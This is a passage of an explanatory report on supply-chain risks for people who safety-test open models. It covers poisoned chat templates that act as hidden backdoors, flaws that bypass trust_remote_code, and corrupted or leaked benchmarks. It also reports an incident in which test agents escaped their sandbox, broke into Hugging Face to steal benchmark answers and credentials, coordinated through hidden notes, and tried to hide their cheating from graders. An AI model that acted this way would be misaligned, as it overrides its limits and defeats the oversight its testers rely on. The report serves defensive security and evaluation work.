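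Later research examined templates that stay within those restrictions and change only the text the model reads. Fogel demonstrated this for the security company Pillar Security in *LLM Backdoors at the Inference Level* (July 2025) by modifying the template of Phi-4-mini, a small Microsoft model. The modified template added hidden instructions when a user asked for a web page, and the model then put a malicious script into the page. The model answered other requests as usual, and its weights were unchanged.

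Checking the template on the Hub's website would not necessarily have helped. A repository often offers several GGUF files of different sizes, and the site displayed only the first file's template. Fogel found that the first file could be clean while another in the same repository was poisoned.

Hugging Face replied that this was not a vulnerability but a matter of how its site displayed templates. It planned no immediate changes but said it would take the point into account in future designs. The makers of LM Studio, a program for running local models, replied that users are responsible for choosing models they trust. Both replies have some merit, since the software did what its developers intended, but the display misled the users who were careful enough to check the template.

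Fogel and colleagues then measured how reliably such templates work on eighteen models from seven families. They asked each model 500 factual questions under four conditions, with a clean or a poisoned template and with or without a trigger phrase. The trigger was a polite everyday request a user might well add to a question. When it appeared, the poisoned template told the model to give plausible but wrong answers. In a second experiment, the template told the model to include a link the attacker chose. A third experiment used AgentDojo, a set of tasks for AI agents in settings such as banking and travel, to see whether a template could make an agent carry out an attacker's task.

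| Measurement | Clean template or no trigger | Poisoned template with trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | About 90% | 15% |
| Planted link in plain view | 0% | 90% |
| Planted link hidden in the answer's code | 0% | 81% |
| Planted link in encoded form | 0% | 67% |
| Attacker's task done by Mistral-8B | Under 1% | 61% |
| Attacker's task done by GPT-OSS-20B | Under 1% | 69% |
| Attacker's task done by Qwen3-8B | Under 1% | 19% |

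The wrong answers were fluent and close to the truth, so a reader who did not know the subject would have had little reason to doubt them. Qwen3-8B did better than the other agents. When it did not follow the hidden instructions, this was usually because it focused on the user's task or ran out of space for its reasoning, not because it recognized the attack.

The attack does not seem to depend on the program that runs the model, although the evidence comes from only three of the study's eighteen models, each with 7 or 8 billion parameters. When the researchers repeated the test with these three models on all four programs in the study, the results differed from the original ones by less than 5% on average. This is expected, since each program applies the same template before the model receives the text.

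Defenses against malicious input did little. One AgentDojo defense marks off the outside material that an agent reads, such as emails and web pages, so that the agent does not treat it as instructions. It made no measurable difference, because the hidden instructions came from the template, not from that material. In a separate agent benchmark, one defense cut Mistral-8B's rate from 83% to 36%, but the agent then failed all of its legitimate tasks. The researchers also uploaded poisoned files to the Hub, where the scanners raised no warning about them, and later removed the files.

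### Why a template matters to a safety test

The template sets the exact text that the model reads, so changing the template changes the test. With a local server such as Ollama, the harness typically sends the conversation and the server applies the template. The harness's log can therefore contain every prompt as the tester wrote it but omit text that the model received.

Fogel and colleagues also tested templates as a safety measure on one model from each family. A safety-oriented template, combined with similar instructions in the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions to the model), raised the refusal rate for malicious prompts by 12.5% on average. The models still answered every question in a harmless test set. A tester unaware of the added text would credit the model's training with refusals that came partly from the template.

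A careless volunteer could also make a model look less safe by getting the prompt format wrong. Fogel and colleagues cite an earlier study, *ChatBug*, which found that a format different from the one used in training can lead a model to comply with requests it would otherwise refuse.

Two repositories can hold identical safetensors files but different templates, so a tester who matches only the hashes of the weights may wrongly conclude that two tests covered the same system. Running the model on a few sample prompts is also unlikely to reveal a poisoned template. In the experiments, poisoned templates produced exactly the same text as clean ones when the trigger was absent.

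Unlike a backdoor in the weights, a template is readable text. Fogel and colleagues released a tool that extracts the template from a GGUF file and compares it with the one the original developer published. They doubt this would work across the whole Hub, because many companies customize their templates for good reasons and every customization would be flagged. They also describe a scanner that looks for suspicious combinations of instructions. It would have caught their own poisoned files, but they admit that a careful attacker could disguise a template to get past it.

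False alarms are a smaller problem for safety testers, because a tester reporting on a developer's model needs to know about any departure from the developer's template, even an innocent one. The amount of reading is also manageable, since a single test involves only one or two templates, and the 1.8 million GGUF files on the Hub contained only 3,130 distinct ones. If the harness or the server allows it, the tester can supply the developer's template directly instead of using the one in the downloaded file.

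## Code that comes with a model repository

Some model repositories also contain Python files, called remote code, that run on the tester's machine when the model loads, even if the weights are in safetensors format.

### Why some models need their own Python files

A configuration file can specify the number of layers in a network or the size of its vocabulary, but not a calculation that the loading program has no code for. *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting* (Siddiq, Romel and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a new method for encoding the position of each word. Without the developer's code, every user would have to rewrite that part of the model.

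The configuration lists the Python files that the package should fetch. For example, the repository of DeepSeek-R1, an open reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, contains a file named `configuration_deepseek.py`. The model's `config.json` refers to it with an entry like this:

`"auto_map": {"AutoConfig": "configuration_deepseek.DeepseekV3Config"}`

The part before the dot is the name of the file, and the part after it is a class that the file defines. An entry can also point to a different repository, according to SentinelOne's *CVE-2025-66448*, so the code may not be in the repository the tester looked at. The package then imports the file. Importing a Python file executes its top-level instructions, even those unrelated to the model.

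Siddiq and colleagues found custom code in 36,697 (1.74%) of the 2,107,935 model repositories on the Hub. Of the repositories with custom code, 64.4% were for generating text. Developers created dozens of these custom-code repositories a month in late 2022, and 4,898 in April 2025.

Reading this code before running it is often feasible. The researchers collected 128,487 Python files from the Hub and four smaller sites and found that 67,009 of them could run while a model loads, an average of about one and a half per repository. They also searched the code for known signs of malware. Most matches on the Hub were to a marker for a 3D graphics format, and the researchers saw no clear evidence of embedded malware. This is mildly reassuring, but a search for known patterns can miss new ones.

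### What `trust_remote_code=True` permits

When the `trust_remote_code` flag is off, Hugging Face's software is supposed to stop if a model needs custom code. *FaceHugger* (Zaban and Shani, 2026) reproduces one of the software's error messages, which includes the name of the Python file, a link to it and instructions for allowing it to run.

When the flag is on, the code runs with all the permissions of the tester's account, so it can read files, open network connections and start other programs as well as build the neural network. None of the five sites that Siddiq and colleagues studied provides comprehensive isolation for such code.

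Many users misunderstand the flag. Siddiq and colleagues analyzed 612 online discussions and code changes and found that some developers believed it only let the software load metadata. Others confused it with choosing a version of the model and thought that doing one made the other unnecessary.

### Setting the flag for a batch of models

Harnesses differ in how easily a tester can turn the flag on. According to the UK AI Security Institute, testers using Inspect have to set it explicitly for a specific model, and it then covers both the model and its tokenizer. If the tester runs the model through vLLM instead, Inspect passes the settings on, and the protection depends on how vLLM handles them.

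LM Evaluation Harness has a single `--trust_remote_code` option, which applies to the whole run rather than to a named repository. In an older version, a copy of which is on Hugging Face, the option also allowed code from datasets. MASEval, another evaluation library, turns the flag on by default in one of its classes for scoring Hugging Face models, so a tester can allow a model repository's code to run without knowing it.

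Suppose a tester picks 200 models at random from the Hub. At a rate of 1.74%, three or four of them will contain custom code. If the tester sets the flag for the whole batch so that those few will load, the owners of the other 196 or so also get permission to run code, and any of them could add some before the next run. The tester also loses the error messages that would have shown which repositories contain code. Any custom code that runs has access to the keys and logs for the entire batch.

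It is safer to load the batch of models with `trust_remote_code` off, note which ones fail, read their code and allow it for those models alone. This takes more work, and some organizations have instead refused all custom code, including Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open models. When Q-bert asked in *Why is "trust_remote_code" not supported?* to submit models with the then-new Mamba architecture, a maintainer replied that the machines running the tests were not sandboxed.

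That was a sensible precaution, but it left models with custom code out of the results. In *Feature Request*, another discussion on the leaderboard's page, a user complained that researchers could not benchmark such models there and asked for the evaluation code so that they could test them themselves.

### Code that ran with the flag off

Leaving `trust_remote_code` off has not always kept a repository's code from running. A flaw in the transformers package, CVE-2026-4372, let a model's configuration file trigger code execution even with the flag off. Pluto Security, which found the flaw, describes the cause in *One Line. Zero Warnings. Full Compromise*. The package copied every field from a downloaded configuration into its own settings, including private settings that only its own code should have changed. One of these settings could make the package download optimized code from the Hub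 and import it without checking the flag or showing a warning.

According to Pluto Security, the flaw affected versions 4.56.0 through 5.2.x, and only on machines that had the optional `kernels` package installed. Hugging Face released the first vulnerable version on August 29, 2025 and fixed the flaw 187 days later, in version 5.3.0 on March 4, 2026. OSV's *CVE-2026-4372* (2026) lists all versions before 5.3.0 as affected, but Pluto Security says the vulnerable code did not exist before 4.56.0.

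Pluto Security counted about 232 million downloads of vulnerable versions, and *Malicious Hugging Face Models Could Trigger Remote Code Execution* (Underhill, 2026) repeated the figure. This greatly overstates the number of people at risk, because the kernels package had only about 1.7 million downloads in the same period and one machine can account for many downloads. However, kernels is most common on machines with graphics processors, which testers use to run open models.

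Hugging Face released the fix about ten days after Pluto Security's report, but the public advisory did not appear until May 24, 81 days later. Until then, users had only a line in the release notes that mentioned "a security vulnerability" among routine fixes. The fixed version ignores two private settings when it reads a configuration, and it requires the flag for optimized code from outside Hugging Face's official collection. Pluto Security would have preferred a list of permitted settings, because a list of forbidden ones works only if developers think of every dangerous setting.

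Hugging Face's diffusers package, which runs models that generate images, video and audio, had three related flaws. Their CVE entries appeared in May 2026, and Zaban and Shani of the security company Zafran published a detailed account on July 27. In all three, the package checked the flag while downloading a model but loaded the code in a later step, without checking again.

| Flaw | Severity (out of 10) | Why the check failed |
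|---|---|---|
| CVE-2026-44827 | 8.8 | The check and the loader recognized custom code by different rules, so the loader could run a file that the check had missed |
| CVE-2026-45804 | 7.5 | The package fetched the configuration and the other files in separate requests, and the owner could change the repository between them |
| CVE-2026-44513 | 8.8 | The check did not cover models loaded from a local folder, or code that came from a second repository |

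In each case, a stranger's code could run on the tester's machine even with the flag off. CVE-2026-45804 was the hardest to exploit. Zaban and Shani measured a gap of about 0.3 seconds between the two requests, and the attack worked only on a fresh download, so an attacker would have needed a popular repository and many attempts. Naming an exact commit prevents this attack because both requests then return files from the same version.

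CVE-2026-44513 could affect even careful testers. GitLab's *CVE-2026-44513* (2026) explains that the check was part of the download function, so it did not run when someone loaded a saved copy of a model with the flag off. The transformers package had a similar weakness. It trusted local folders and ran custom text-generation code from them without requiring the flag, until the change recorded in SemanticDiff's *Require `trust_remote_code` to run a local-directory `custom_generate`*.

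Version 0.38.0 of diffusers fixed all three flaws by moving the check to the point where the code loads. Zaban and Shani date the release to April 30, 2026, while Mascellino (2026), in *Bugs in Hugging Face Diffusers Bypass Custom Code Safeguard*, gives May 1. As of November 26, HOL's *Diffusers* (2026), a page in a security company's tracker, did not mark CVE-2026-44513 as known to be exploited.

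Zaban and Shani also reported a flaw in the transformers package that affects people who have turned the flag on. In some cases, the package reads the configuration from one version of a repository and the code from a newer one. An owner could therefore replace harmless code after a tester had read and approved it. The package prints a warning but runs the new code. Hugging Face's security team has acknowledged the problem.

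vLLM needed three separate fixes. In versions before 0.11.1, it could run code named in a model's configuration with the flag off, according to SentinelOne. Its developers later fixed a broader form of the problem that occurred at startup. They then had to fix CVE-2026-27893, in which vLLM's own files for two model families turned the flag on regardless of what the user had chosen. This last flaw affected versions from 0.10.1 until 0.18.0, according to OSV's *CVE-2026-27893* (2026). The faulty lines had survived both earlier fixes because they were in a different part of the program, as OSV's *GHSA-7972-pg2x-xr59* explains.

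The flag works only if every part of a program that can load code checks it, so a new feature that omits the check creates a way around it. As with `weights_only`, the safe setting is still worthwhile, because an attacker then needs a bug to get past it. But it does not make it safe to load an unknown model on a machine full of credentials. Pluto Security recommends loading models in an isolated process with no production credentials and restricted network access.

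### A program that turned the flag on by itself

LMDeploy is an open-source program for running language models. According to GitLab's *CVE-2026-46517* (2026), it set `trust_remote_code=True` whenever it looked up a model's architecture and gave users no option to turn the flag off. Custom code in any repository a tester loaded could therefore run without the tester's consent. The flaw affects all versions up to 0.12.3, and GitLab listed no fix as of June 10, 2026.

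The advisory describes the problem as an unsafe default: the user types the name of a repository and LMDeploy loads it. It distinguishes this from a classical supply-chain flaw, in which an attacker compromises a source that used to be harmless. Comparable programs make users opt in to remote code, so that someone who follows a tutorial and types the wrong name does not run an attacker's code by accident.

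This is a fair description of the cause, since nobody had to tamper with LMDeploy or with an existing model. But it gives too much weight to the user having typed the name. Choosing a model is different from agreeing to run its author's code, and a safety tester may have chosen the model because they distrust its author. A repository can also change after the tester first chooses it. Taking over a repository that a tester had used for months would be a supply-chain attack in the classical sense, and LMDeploy would run the attacker's code without requiring the tester's approval.

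The advisory's text lowers the severity to 5.5 out of 10 on the grounds that the user has to load the model, but GitLab's page also shows a score of 7.8. The higher score is more convincing because the standard formula used to calculate it already accounts for required user action.

### Why a repository name is not an identity

Some organizations decide whether to allow remote code based on the account that published it. The cloud provider Exoscale, for instance, permits it only from 19 organizations on the Hub, including Meta, Microsoft and DeepSeek (*Trusted Models*). This is reasonable for large, active accounts, because nobody else can register a name that is in use. It would not help if someone stole an approved organization's credentials, and it is even less reliable for names that their owners have abandoned.

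If the owner of the Hub model `AIOrg/Translator_v1` deletes the AIOrg account, a stranger can register the AIOrg name and upload a different model as `Translator_v1`. In *Model Namespace Reuse*, Saraf and Balassiano (2025) describe two ways this can happen. They work for Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks.

If the owner deletes the account, programs that load the model fail, which alerts their users. If the owner first transfers the model to another account, the Hub redirects requests from the old name to the new one, so the programs keep working and users may not notice when the owner deletes the old account. Once a stranger registers the old name, the redirect stops and the same request returns the stranger's model.

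Saraf and Balassiano tested this on two commercial services. Google's Vertex AI still listed some Hub models as verified after their owners had deleted their accounts. The researchers registered one of the abandoned names, uploaded a model containing their own code and deployed it through Vertex AI. The code gave them access to the container running the model, a restricted environment within Google's cloud. The same method worked on Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry, where they obtained the permissions of the machine serving the model. They removed their code from both models afterwards.

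They also found thousands of open-source projects that referred to models by names that anyone could register. Some of the names were in default settings, documentation and example notebooks. This is a particular problem for safety testers who repeat older studies, since they may copy a model's name from code that nobody has maintained for years.

The researchers reported the problem to Google in February 2025, and Google now scans daily for models whose owners have disappeared and blocks their deployment. This protects Vertex AI's users but not people who download directly from the Hub. In September 2025, Saraf and Balassiano said that the risk remained. They showed that the method is practical but did not show that criminals had used it.

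### Loading by name and loading by commit

Hugging Face's *Loading models* uses a small image model to show how to request an exact version. These two requests, adapted from that guide, differ only in the last line:

```python
# By name
AutoModelForImageClassification.from_pretrained(
    "sgugger/custom-resnet50d",
    trust_remote_code=True)

# By commit
AutoModelForImageClassification.from_pretrained(
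    "sgugger/custom-resnet50d",
    trust_remote_code=True,
    revision="ed94a7c6247d8aedce4647f00f20de6875b5b292")
```

If a request doesn't name a revision, the transformers package uses "main", according to Hugging Face's *Transformers documentation*. A request that names a revision and one that doesn't may return the same files on the day the tester reads the code, but they can return different files later if the tester has no saved copy.

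| Later event on the Hub | Loading by name | Loading by commit |
|---|---|---|
| The owner uploads new code | The new code runs | The original code runs |
| The owner deletes the account | Error | Error |
| A stranger registers the name and uploads another model | The stranger's code runs | Error, because the new repository does not contain that commit |

If a stranger copied the original repository along with its history, the second request would work again. But the commit identifier depends on the contents, so the tester would get the original files.

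Hugging Face strongly recommends specifying a commit for models with custom code. The tester still has to read the code, because the chosen commit may itself be unsafe. Specifying a commit also doesn't always pin everything that runs. If the configuration points to code in a second repository, the tester has to pin that repository separately with the `code_revision` setting. The code may also download more files when it runs. Siddiq and colleagues ran Bandit, a program that looks for risky patterns in Python, on custom code from the Hub, and it flagged 3,803 unsafe downloads from the Hub itself.

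## Test datasets from third parties

Dataset repositories have also contained Python files that run on the tester's machine. But a dataset can spoil a safety test without running any code, if its rows are wrong or have changed, or if the model under test can obtain the answers.

### Loading scripts

Some researchers publish data in an unusual format, or data that needs preparation before use. For these cases, Hugging Face's datasets library used to run a loading script, a Python file named after the repository (`my_dataset.py` in `my_dataset`, for example). According to Hugging Face's *Create a dataset loading script*, the script described the columns, downloaded the data files, sorted them into parts such as training and test, and produced the rows one by one. Like remote code in a model repository, it ran with all the tester's permissions.

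Scripts also made pinning less useful, because they could download data from any website. Hugging Face's example script for SQuAD, a reading-comprehension test, fetched the questions from the SQuAD project's web page. Pinning the repository to one commit would have kept the script the same, but whoever ran the web page could still have changed the questions. The repository could record how many examples the dataset should have, but checking that number would not detect an edited row.

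Hugging Face withdrew support for dataset scripts in stages. At first, the library ran a script even if the user had not set `trust_remote_code`, and only printed a warning. Hugging Face's *Load a dataset from the Hub* advised users to review scripts and their authors, even though the company scanned every upload for malware. Later, the library refused to run a script unless the user set the flag. Version 4.0.0 removed support for scripts, along with the flag. *OpenAI's accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened* (Willison, 2026) dates that release to July 2025.

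Hugging Face had also turned off the Hub's dataset viewer, which displays rows in a browser, for datasets with a script because some people were abusing it, according to the forum thread *Dataset repo requires arbitrary Python code execution*.

The usual replacement is Parquet, a table format that holds data and no code. Hugging Face had already made Parquet copies of most datasets that had scripts, but some well-known benchmarks still depended on the original files. NelsonGc reported in *Datasets 4.0.0 RuntimeError* that GAIA, a set of tasks for general-purpose AI assistants, stopped loading under the new version. A maintainer replied that they had no time to convert it, and another user then offered a Parquet version.

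LM Evaluation Harness moved two of its reasoning tests, PIQA and BBH, to Parquet versions in release 0.4.9, according to ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of lm-eval*. The next release, on August 4, 2025, required a version of the datasets library older than 4.0.0 so that `trust_remote_code` would keep working. Sutawika, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2025) describe this restriction as temporary in *EleutherAI/lm-evaluation-harness*. In the forum thread *Dataset scripts are no longer supported*, a user whose script had stopped working was also advised to install an older version.

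Installing an older library keeps old benchmarks usable, but it also lets strangers' code run again. Conversion is safer for the tester, although someone still has to run or rewrite the script once, and everyone else then relies on that person's copy. The GAIA volunteer, for instance, had to decide how to handle attachments including PDFs, images and spreadsheets, and suggested keeping a column of file paths. As with converted weights, a tester should check the copy against the original before comparing results.

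### Wrong and altered rows

Like AgentHarm, the language test collection SuperGLUE has changed while keeping its name. Hugging Face reproduces the version history from the dataset's loading script, and one entry records a change from a trial version of the benchmark to the full release.

Harness maintainers also change the data a test uses and how that data is presented to the model. In release 0.4.9, LM Evaluation Harness switched to a different copy of MMLU, a widely used test of general knowledge. It also limited a new copy of a hard mathematics test to problems at the highest difficulty level, to keep the test consistent. The next release removed a repeated instruction to think step by step from the BBH prompts. Version 0.4.10 fixed a problem that added stray spaces to MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, according to Sutawika and colleagues.

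These corrections are all reasonable, but the release notes do not include measurements of their effect on scores. Anyone comparing results from before and after a correction would need to rerun the older test to find out how much of the difference came from the model.

ExploitGym shows how large the effect of faulty test items could be. This benchmark, published in May 2026, contains 898 tasks in which AI agents try to turn known software flaws into working attacks. Its creators said that some of the tasks might be impossible. OpenAI looked into this and found that no model had solved 198 of the tasks across many attempts in its own tests.

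An impossible task lowers every model's score. Willison quotes how many tasks three models solved in the original ExploitGym study. The last column below shows what their scores would be if all 198 unsolved tasks were impossible and left out.

| Model | Tasks solved | Share of all 898 tasks | Share of the other 700 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 157 | 17.5% | 22.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 120 | 13.4% | 17.1% |
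| GPT-5.4 | 54 | 6.0% | 7.7% |

Some of the 198 tasks may be very hard rather than impossible, in which case the right figure for each model lies between the two percentages. The ranking stays the same either way, so the faulty tasks would matter little to someone who only wants to know which model is best. They matter more to a developer who has decided in advance to add safeguards once a model passes, say, 20% on a test of dangerous skills, because impossible tasks make the model look safer than it is.

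Faulty prompts can do the same in red-teaming. In the earlier example, a model gave 60 harmful answers to 400 prompts, a rate of 15%. If a bad revision garbles 40 of the prompts so badly that no answer to them could be harmful, and the other 360 still draw harmful answers 15% of the time, the harness counts 54 harmful answers and reports a rate of 13.5%. The model hasn't changed, and the reported rate doesn't show that any prompts were damaged.

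Test material can also change through tampering. OpenAI found that, during a cybersecurity evaluation in July 2026, an agent running on one of its own research models replaced a trusted software image in OpenAI's package cache with one the agent controlled. The trusted image belonged to CyberGym, another cybersecurity benchmark, and contained the environment for running a test. If OpenAI's systems had loaded the replacement as the agent's target, the agent could have completed its task without finding a real weakness.

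OpenAI found no evidence that any test ran the replacement image, so the swap is not known to have changed a score. The replacement had the same trusted name as the original, so checking the name would not have revealed the swap. A tester who had recorded the original's hash could have detected it.

### Answers that a model can find

Even a benchmark with perfect questions can produce misleading scores if the model has access to the answers. Yang, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Measurement-First Auditing of Agentic Leaderboards*, looked for such access in nine test setups on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a public ranking of AI agents. They considered whether the answers could have been in the model's training data, whether an agent could look them up during the test, and whether the test software might pass them to the model or the grader.

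They rated each route as open, partly open, closed or unknown.

| Possible route to the answers | Open | Partly open | Closed | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | 0 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Lookup during the test | 7 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Leak through the test software | 4 | 2 | 0 | 3 |

The column is all zeros partly because the researchers rated a route as closed only if they had complete evidence that it was shut, so a setup with missing records could not earn that rating. For training data, they could not establish whether the answers had appeared online before the models' training ended. In eight of the nine setups, however, both the tasks and material containing the solutions were public.

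Confirmed leaks were less common. The researchers found leaks in four setups, all caused by the test software. The leaks in AssistantBench, SciCode and the airline part of TAU-bench were still present at the time of the audit, while the one in USACO, a set of programming contest problems, was in an older version. The researchers did not confirm that an agent had looked up answers in any of the nine setups. The leaderboard's records show 29 visits to copies of GAIA, but by a different agent from the one in the audited setup.

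Yang and colleagues tested how easily solutions could be looked up for tasks from SWE-bench Verified, in which a model has to fix real bugs in open-source software. They ran 40 web searches for 20 tasks. In 35 searches, at least one of the top ten results was linked to the task. Seven searches led directly to the official solution, and another 23 led to part of it. An agent with a search tool could therefore come across a solution while doing legitimate research on the bug.

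It is harder to show that exposure has raised scores. Yang and colleagues matched SWE-bench tasks with similar bug reports that came from the same software projects but were not in the benchmark. They asked two models, without web access, to predict which file the developers had changed to fix each bug. A model that had memorized the benchmark should do better on the benchmark's bugs.

The researchers began with 199 pairs but could use only 100. They discarded a pair if the text of either bug report named the file, because a model could then answer by reading the report. They also removed one pair whose two reports described the same bug.

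| Model | Correct on benchmark bugs | Correct on similar bugs | Difference, with 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 71% | 61% | 10 points (−3 to 23) |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 64% | 57% | 7 points (−7 to 21) |

Both models did better on the benchmark, as they would if they had memorized answers. But both intervals include zero, so the differences could be due to chance. Even a clear difference might not have come from memorization, because people selected the tasks in SWE-bench Verified for being well described, which could make them easier. The study gives good reason to worry about exposed answers, but does not show that they have inflated any model's score.

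### The July 2026 breach of Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI models that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face to get a benchmark's answers. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on July 16, before it knew who was responsible. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the intruder used a malicious dataset to exploit two code-execution paths in the software that processes datasets on its servers. The intruder then took credentials and moved into several internal systems over a weekend.

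Hugging Face later corrected part of this account in a detailed timeline, whose summary appears in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026). One of the two paths only returned files from the server, including secret keys. The other used a template in the dataset's configuration to run the intruder's code. Both went through the same data loader, which took its settings from the dataset. A dataset could therefore still run code on the Hub's own machines a year after the datasets library stopped running loading scripts.

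Hugging Face's logs contained more than 17,000 events from July 9 to July 13. Most of the actions failed, Forlini (2026) reported in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, but the agents could try so many approaches that a few successes were enough. The company first tried to analyze the logs with commercial AI models, but their safeguards blocked requests containing real attack commands. It switched to GLM-5.2, an open model that it could run on its own servers. Safety testers who need to examine a suspicious file may also find that commercial models block their requests.

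On July 21, OpenAI (2026) announced that its own models were responsible, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype that the company says it never intended to release. OpenAI had been running ExploitGym on them with some safeguards turned off to measure their maximum capabilities. The models escaped the test environment through a previously unknown flaw in its package cache. They inferred that Hugging Face might host ExploitGym's solutions, and they obtained test solutions from Hugging Face's production database.

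OpenAI connected its models to the break-in only on July 20, a week after the intrusion had ended and four days after Hugging Face's announcement. In late June, staff investigating an alert had already linked unusual network activity to an ExploitGym run and decided they did not need to stop it. OpenAI acknowledges in its technical report on the incident that some early signals could have led to a faster response.

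Hugging Face found no evidence of tampering with public models, datasets or Spaces (user-hosted apps), and found its published packages and container images clean. The only customer content the intruder accessed was five datasets that appeared to be connected to ExploitGym and CyberGym. According to OpenAI, the agents also modified one of Hugging Face's private code repositories and proposed a change that never reached a release. These findings are reassuring for people who downloaded models or data that week, and the two companies' accounts are consistent on this point. The findings rest mainly on the companies' own investigations, though both hired outside security specialists.

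Hugging Face advised users to replace their access tokens as a precaution. The advice was sensible because OpenAI's investigation found that an agent had collected 14 users' credentials from a public dataset on the Hub and confirmed that the accounts had write access. A tester who trusts a dataset because of its publisher is therefore also trusting the publisher to keep their credentials secret.

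### What the breach means for a score

ExploitGym is supposed to measure whether a model can build a working attack. A harness that checks only the final answer would give a copied solution the same credit as an original one. For example, a hypothetical model that solved 157 tasks honestly and copied answers to the 198 that no model had solved would raise its score from 17.5% to 39.5%. In practice, most of the cheating involved the unsolved tasks, which made up 22% of the benchmark but 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another, according to OpenAI. Success on a task that no earlier model has solved is therefore a good reason to read the full record of the attempt.

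An inflated score would not necessarily have made the models look more dangerous than they were, because breaking into a well-defended company takes considerable skill, arguably more than many of the benchmark's tasks. The score would have been wrong about which tasks the models could solve, and would have left out the break-in, the most important evidence of what they could do.

Agents in separate test runs left notes for one another in the package cache, sharing tools, credentials and requests for help. Testers often run a benchmark several times and trust the result more if the runs agree, but this assumes that the runs are independent. If one run can pass information to another, agreement may only mean that both used the same stolen material.

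Testers also face a trade-off when they decide how long a model may work. A short attempt can underestimate a model's abilities, so OpenAI let some agents reason far more than its public products allow. But the longer an agent worked, the more opportunity it had to cheat, and the more likely it was to probe its surroundings and join the exchange of notes.

The rest of the test setup also matters. In preliminary experiments after the incident, OpenAI found that a model attacked the surrounding infrastructure during ExploitGym more than 100 times less often when it ran with the software and standing instructions of OpenAI's public products. This suggests that the stripped-down test exaggerated how often customers would see such behavior, but it is weaker evidence about what the model would do if someone removed those instructions.

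Benchmarks are commonly protected by keeping the answers private, but some of the material the agents took had been in private storage on the Hub. Testers therefore also need to check how a model arrived at its answers. The models sometimes tried to hide their cheating from the automated grader by erasing or altering their outputs. None of the attempts that OpenAI observed changed the logs its graders and monitors relied on. The models also described their intentions openly in their written reasoning, so a reviewer who read it could have caught cheating that the final answers did not reveal.

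## Malicious models found on public hubs

Security researchers have found malicious uploads to the Hugging Face Hub dating back to March 2022. Many of the early ones look like demonstrations by other researchers. The reports from 2026 describe password-stealing malware, cryptocurrency miners and an AI agent that uploaded malware it had created.

### Early finds

In 2024, the security company JFrog found more than 100 models on the Hub that could run code on a user's machine, according to The Next Web's *The AI industry's model and agent skill repositories are full of malware* (2026). The best known, goober2, opened a reverse shell, a connection that lets someone else run commands on the victim's machine. According to DeepLearning.AI's *Some Models Pose Security Risk*, goober2 and many of the other models apparently came from KREONET, a South Korean research network, so security researchers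 may have made them.

Malicious files uploaded for research can still be unsafe to load. *Models Are Codes* (Zhao, Hou et al., 2024) describes ten models from a single account, at least one with a payload similar to goober2's. The uploader had labeled them "for research use" and warned people not to download them, but the code still connected to outside servers with addresses in Sri Lanka, Germany and Poland. A warning on a model's page is also little use when a tester's harness downloads models in bulk, because nobody reads the page.

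In February 2025 another security company, ReversingLabs, reported two PyTorch models with reverse shells, a find it named nullifAI. The Hub's scanners had not flagged either model, probably because the files were packed in an unusual way. The packing also stopped PyTorch's standard function from loading them. The model ReversingLabs examined looked like a proof of concept for testing the method, according to heise online's *Hugging Face: Malicious ML models uncovered on development platform* (2025).

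Some later coverage makes the nullifAI find look bigger and newer than it was. The find consisted of two models and was already 15 months old in May 2026, when The Next Web described nullifAI in the present tense as the technique behind JFrog's 100 models. JFrog's finds came before nullifAI.

Rapid7's *From .pth to p0wned*, last updated in July 2026, describes files that are harder to explain as research. One suspicious account had uploaded four pickle files with names ending in `.pth`, like ordinary PyTorch checkpoints. The three whose sizes Rapid7 lists are 495, 495 and 1,583 bytes, far too small for a useful language model. Loading the files without restrictions ran commands that fetched a remote access trojan, a program that lets an attacker control the machine remotely. The trojan was built with VShell, a tool designed for authorized security exercises but since adopted by criminals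 and suspected state-backed groups. The Hub already showed a warning about the files when Rapid7 looked at them. Rapid7 gives no download count and names no victims.

### Attacks reported in 2026

*Reverse Shell Malware Disguised as Qwen2 Model on Hugging Face* (2026) describes a repository, found on March 30, 2026, that was presented as a version of Qwen2, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba. Instead of real weights, it contained a 10.2 KB pickle file that opened a reverse shell to a rented Amazon server in Singapore. It had been online for three days and had 108 downloads. None of the Hub's scanners had flagged it, though some had not finished checking it. The model has since been removed. The account was called LQCTestingSpace, so this may have been an experiment, although the report classifies it as malicious.

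On May 7, HiddenLayer found a counterfeit of OpenAI's Privacy Filter model among the Hub's top trending repositories. The counterfeit copied OpenAI's description almost word for word but added an instruction to run a script from the repository (HiddenLayer, *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"*, 2026). On Windows, the script installed an infostealer, a program that collects saved passwords, login sessions, cryptocurrency wallets and other secrets. On Linux and macOS, it failed silently.

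The user started the script in this attack by hand, so it did not rely on pickle or `trust_remote_code`, and no setting in a model-loading package would have prevented it. The script fetched its commands from an outside web page, so the attacker could change what it did without touching the repository. Pinning the repository to one commit would not have kept the malware's behavior from changing. HiddenLayer found six more repositories with nearly identical code under another account. Hugging Face removed the counterfeit.

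The largest campaign aimed at model servers began in September and came to light in October. According to a Russian news report, *Хотели запустить Qwen2, а запустили криптоферму* (Antipov, 2026), Pluto Security found 31 malicious repositories under seven accounts, posing as small test versions of Qwen2. The campaign targeted people who run models on GPU servers. If the user had turned on `trust_remote_code`, the repository's Python code ran before any model loaded, without exploiting a software flaw.

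The most popular of these repositories contained no model. Its code installed a cryptocurrency miner, disguised it as a Linux system process and restarted it whenever it stopped. It also deleted rival miners, and some versions opened a reverse shell. Pluto Security discovered the first wave through backup files that the attacker had accidentally left in a test account. Hugging Face and ModelScope, a Chinese hub, then removed the accounts involved, but 19 new repositories appeared within days. A later variant included a script that could break out of a container and take over the host server. When Antipov's report appeared on October 31, Hugging Face had blocked the main repository, but a copy under another account was still available.

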